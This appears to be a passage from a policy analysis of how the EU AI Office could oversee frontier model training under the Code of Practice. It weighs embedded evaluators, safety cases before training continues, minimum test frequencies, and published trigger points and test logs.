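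The call's list of questions omits whether embedded evaluators would report directly to the AI Office, which may be the most important question for enforcement. An evaluator who can report a skipped test only to the company improves the company's controls but leaves the regulator uninformed. The whistleblower tool might let evaluators reach the AI Office anyway, since 高 describes it as a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers. It would be better to settle this in evaluators' contracts than to make them choose between honouring a confidentiality agreement and reporting to the AI Office.

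Evaluators' independence is harder to protect over months than over weeks. Evaluators who work alongside a company's staff may come to share their assumptions, hope for a job there, or worry that a harsh report will end the arrangement. The Office mentions cooling-off periods and rotation of individuals as possible safeguards. But newcomers need time to learn how a company's systems work, and evaluators who change every few months may never understand those systems well enough to notice an omission.

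There may also be too few suitable people. The European Commission selected only 20 organisations for its July workshop on evaluators' qualifications. Placing a team of four at each of the six signatories most likely to have systemic-risk models would take 24 full-time specialists. That is not many for the industry as a whole, but they would often be the same people who evaluate models before release. If embedding took them away from that work, the full assessments could get worse. The Office could reduce the strain by starting with the companies whose models are closest to a risk tier.

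### A safety case before training continues

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore platforms have long had to produce them.

The proposal would fill the largest gap in the Code's timetable, which sets no date during training for a full assessment or for the decision that the risks are acceptable. The training run would stop unless the company had made its safety case. A missed assessment would then be visible because there would be no dated document.

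The burden on the company depends on whether training stops while it prepares the safety case. A 90-day run with a safety case at each of the last three doublings of compute before the end would need them on days 11, 23 and 45. If each case required a four-week pause for evaluation, the run would take 174 days. Few companies would accept that, and expensive chips would sit idle for 12 weeks unless the company had other work for them.

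In a less burdensome version, the company would write its case before the training run and state the range of capabilities it covers. For example, it might argue that its security and containment are adequate as long as the model completes fewer than 30% of attempts at a certain simulated attack. Light tests would then check whether the model was still within that range. If it wasn't, or if the company missed a test, the case would lapse and training would pause until the company made a new one. This would also give companies a strong motive to run the tests on time.

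Such a case would still depend on the quality of the tests. Success rates from ten attempts are imprecise, and skills that emerge during reinforcement learning are hard to forecast, so a company could argue well for a capability range that the model had already left. Writing the case in advance also gives the company a reason to look for evidence that supports continuing, especially after it has paid for the compute.

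Someone outside the company would also have to read the cases. If the company alone decided whether its argument was good enough, the main difference from the present duty would be that the new one had a date. If a regulator had to approve each case, large training runs would in effect need a licence, which the AI Act does not provide for. The AI Office would also have to judge unfamiliar technical arguments within days while a company waited. Confidentiality would be a greater worry than with a Model Report, because the case would describe methods that competitors had not yet seen.

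OpenAI's interest also deserves some scepticism, because a company with large safety teams can produce such documents more easily than a newcomer. But OpenAI would also bear the delays, and it held back its largest planned run in August 2026, so it has some experience of the drawbacks of a pause. The best compromise for the EU would be for companies to send the case to the Office before training passes a stated point, without waiting for approval. The Office could then object to the weakest cases and ignore the rest.

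Even this would need a change to the Code, or to the Act if companies refused to sign the new version. As long as lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers unreleased models, a company could also argue that nobody may demand a safety case for such a model.

### Trigger points that outsiders can check

Setting a minimum frequency for light tests would be a much smaller reform. The drafters could restore the two- to fourfold figure from the second draft as the minimum, perhaps with a maximum number of days between tests. The Office would then only have to check whether a test took place, which takes far less expertise than judging whether a company's schedule was appropriate, as it has to do now.

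A few more automated tests in each run would be a small burden on companies. A rule that counts raw compute or days would also be easier to verify than one based on effective compute, although it would respond less well to new training methods. Companies could reasonably object that a single number doesn't suit every model, and that some companies would treat the minimum as all they had to do. An exemption for models far below any risk tier would address the first objection. To address the second, the Code could keep the duty to choose appropriate trigger points and add the minimum to it.

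Checking that companies follow a fixed schedule would not show the Office whether their tests are good. A company could run a poor test on the right day and appear fully compliant. The schedule would therefore help most if signatories also had to show, from time to time, that their quick tests agree with a thorough one.

Publishing the trigger points would let people outside the AI Office watch for missed assessments. Anthropic's old testing rule was public, so outsiders could compare it with later versions. If every signatory published its rule, researchers could see which companies test least often, and employees deciding whether to report a problem would know what their company had promised. Martino Lena's proposed taxonomy of providers' choices would complement this by making providers' reasons comparable as well as their numbers.

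A rule such as "we test at each doubling of compute" reveals almost nothing about how a company trains its models, so confidentiality is a weak objection to publishing it. The test dates are more sensitive, because a rival could use them to estimate how large a training run is and when the model might be ready. Companies might also promise less if they had to do so in public, since a cautious legal department would prefer a loose rule that nobody can accuse the company of breaking.

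The companies could publish the rule and send the dates only to the AI Office. A short log would be enough, with one line per light test giving the date, the version tested, the compute used so far, the result and what the company decided to do. Testing every two weeks would add 26 lines a year for a model in continuous development. The Office could try this before the Code is revised, because it can request the same information from any provider under Article 91. The companies would still be reporting on themselves, but a false entry could lead to a fine, and the Office could compare the log with an embedded evaluator's observations or a reliable figure for compute use.
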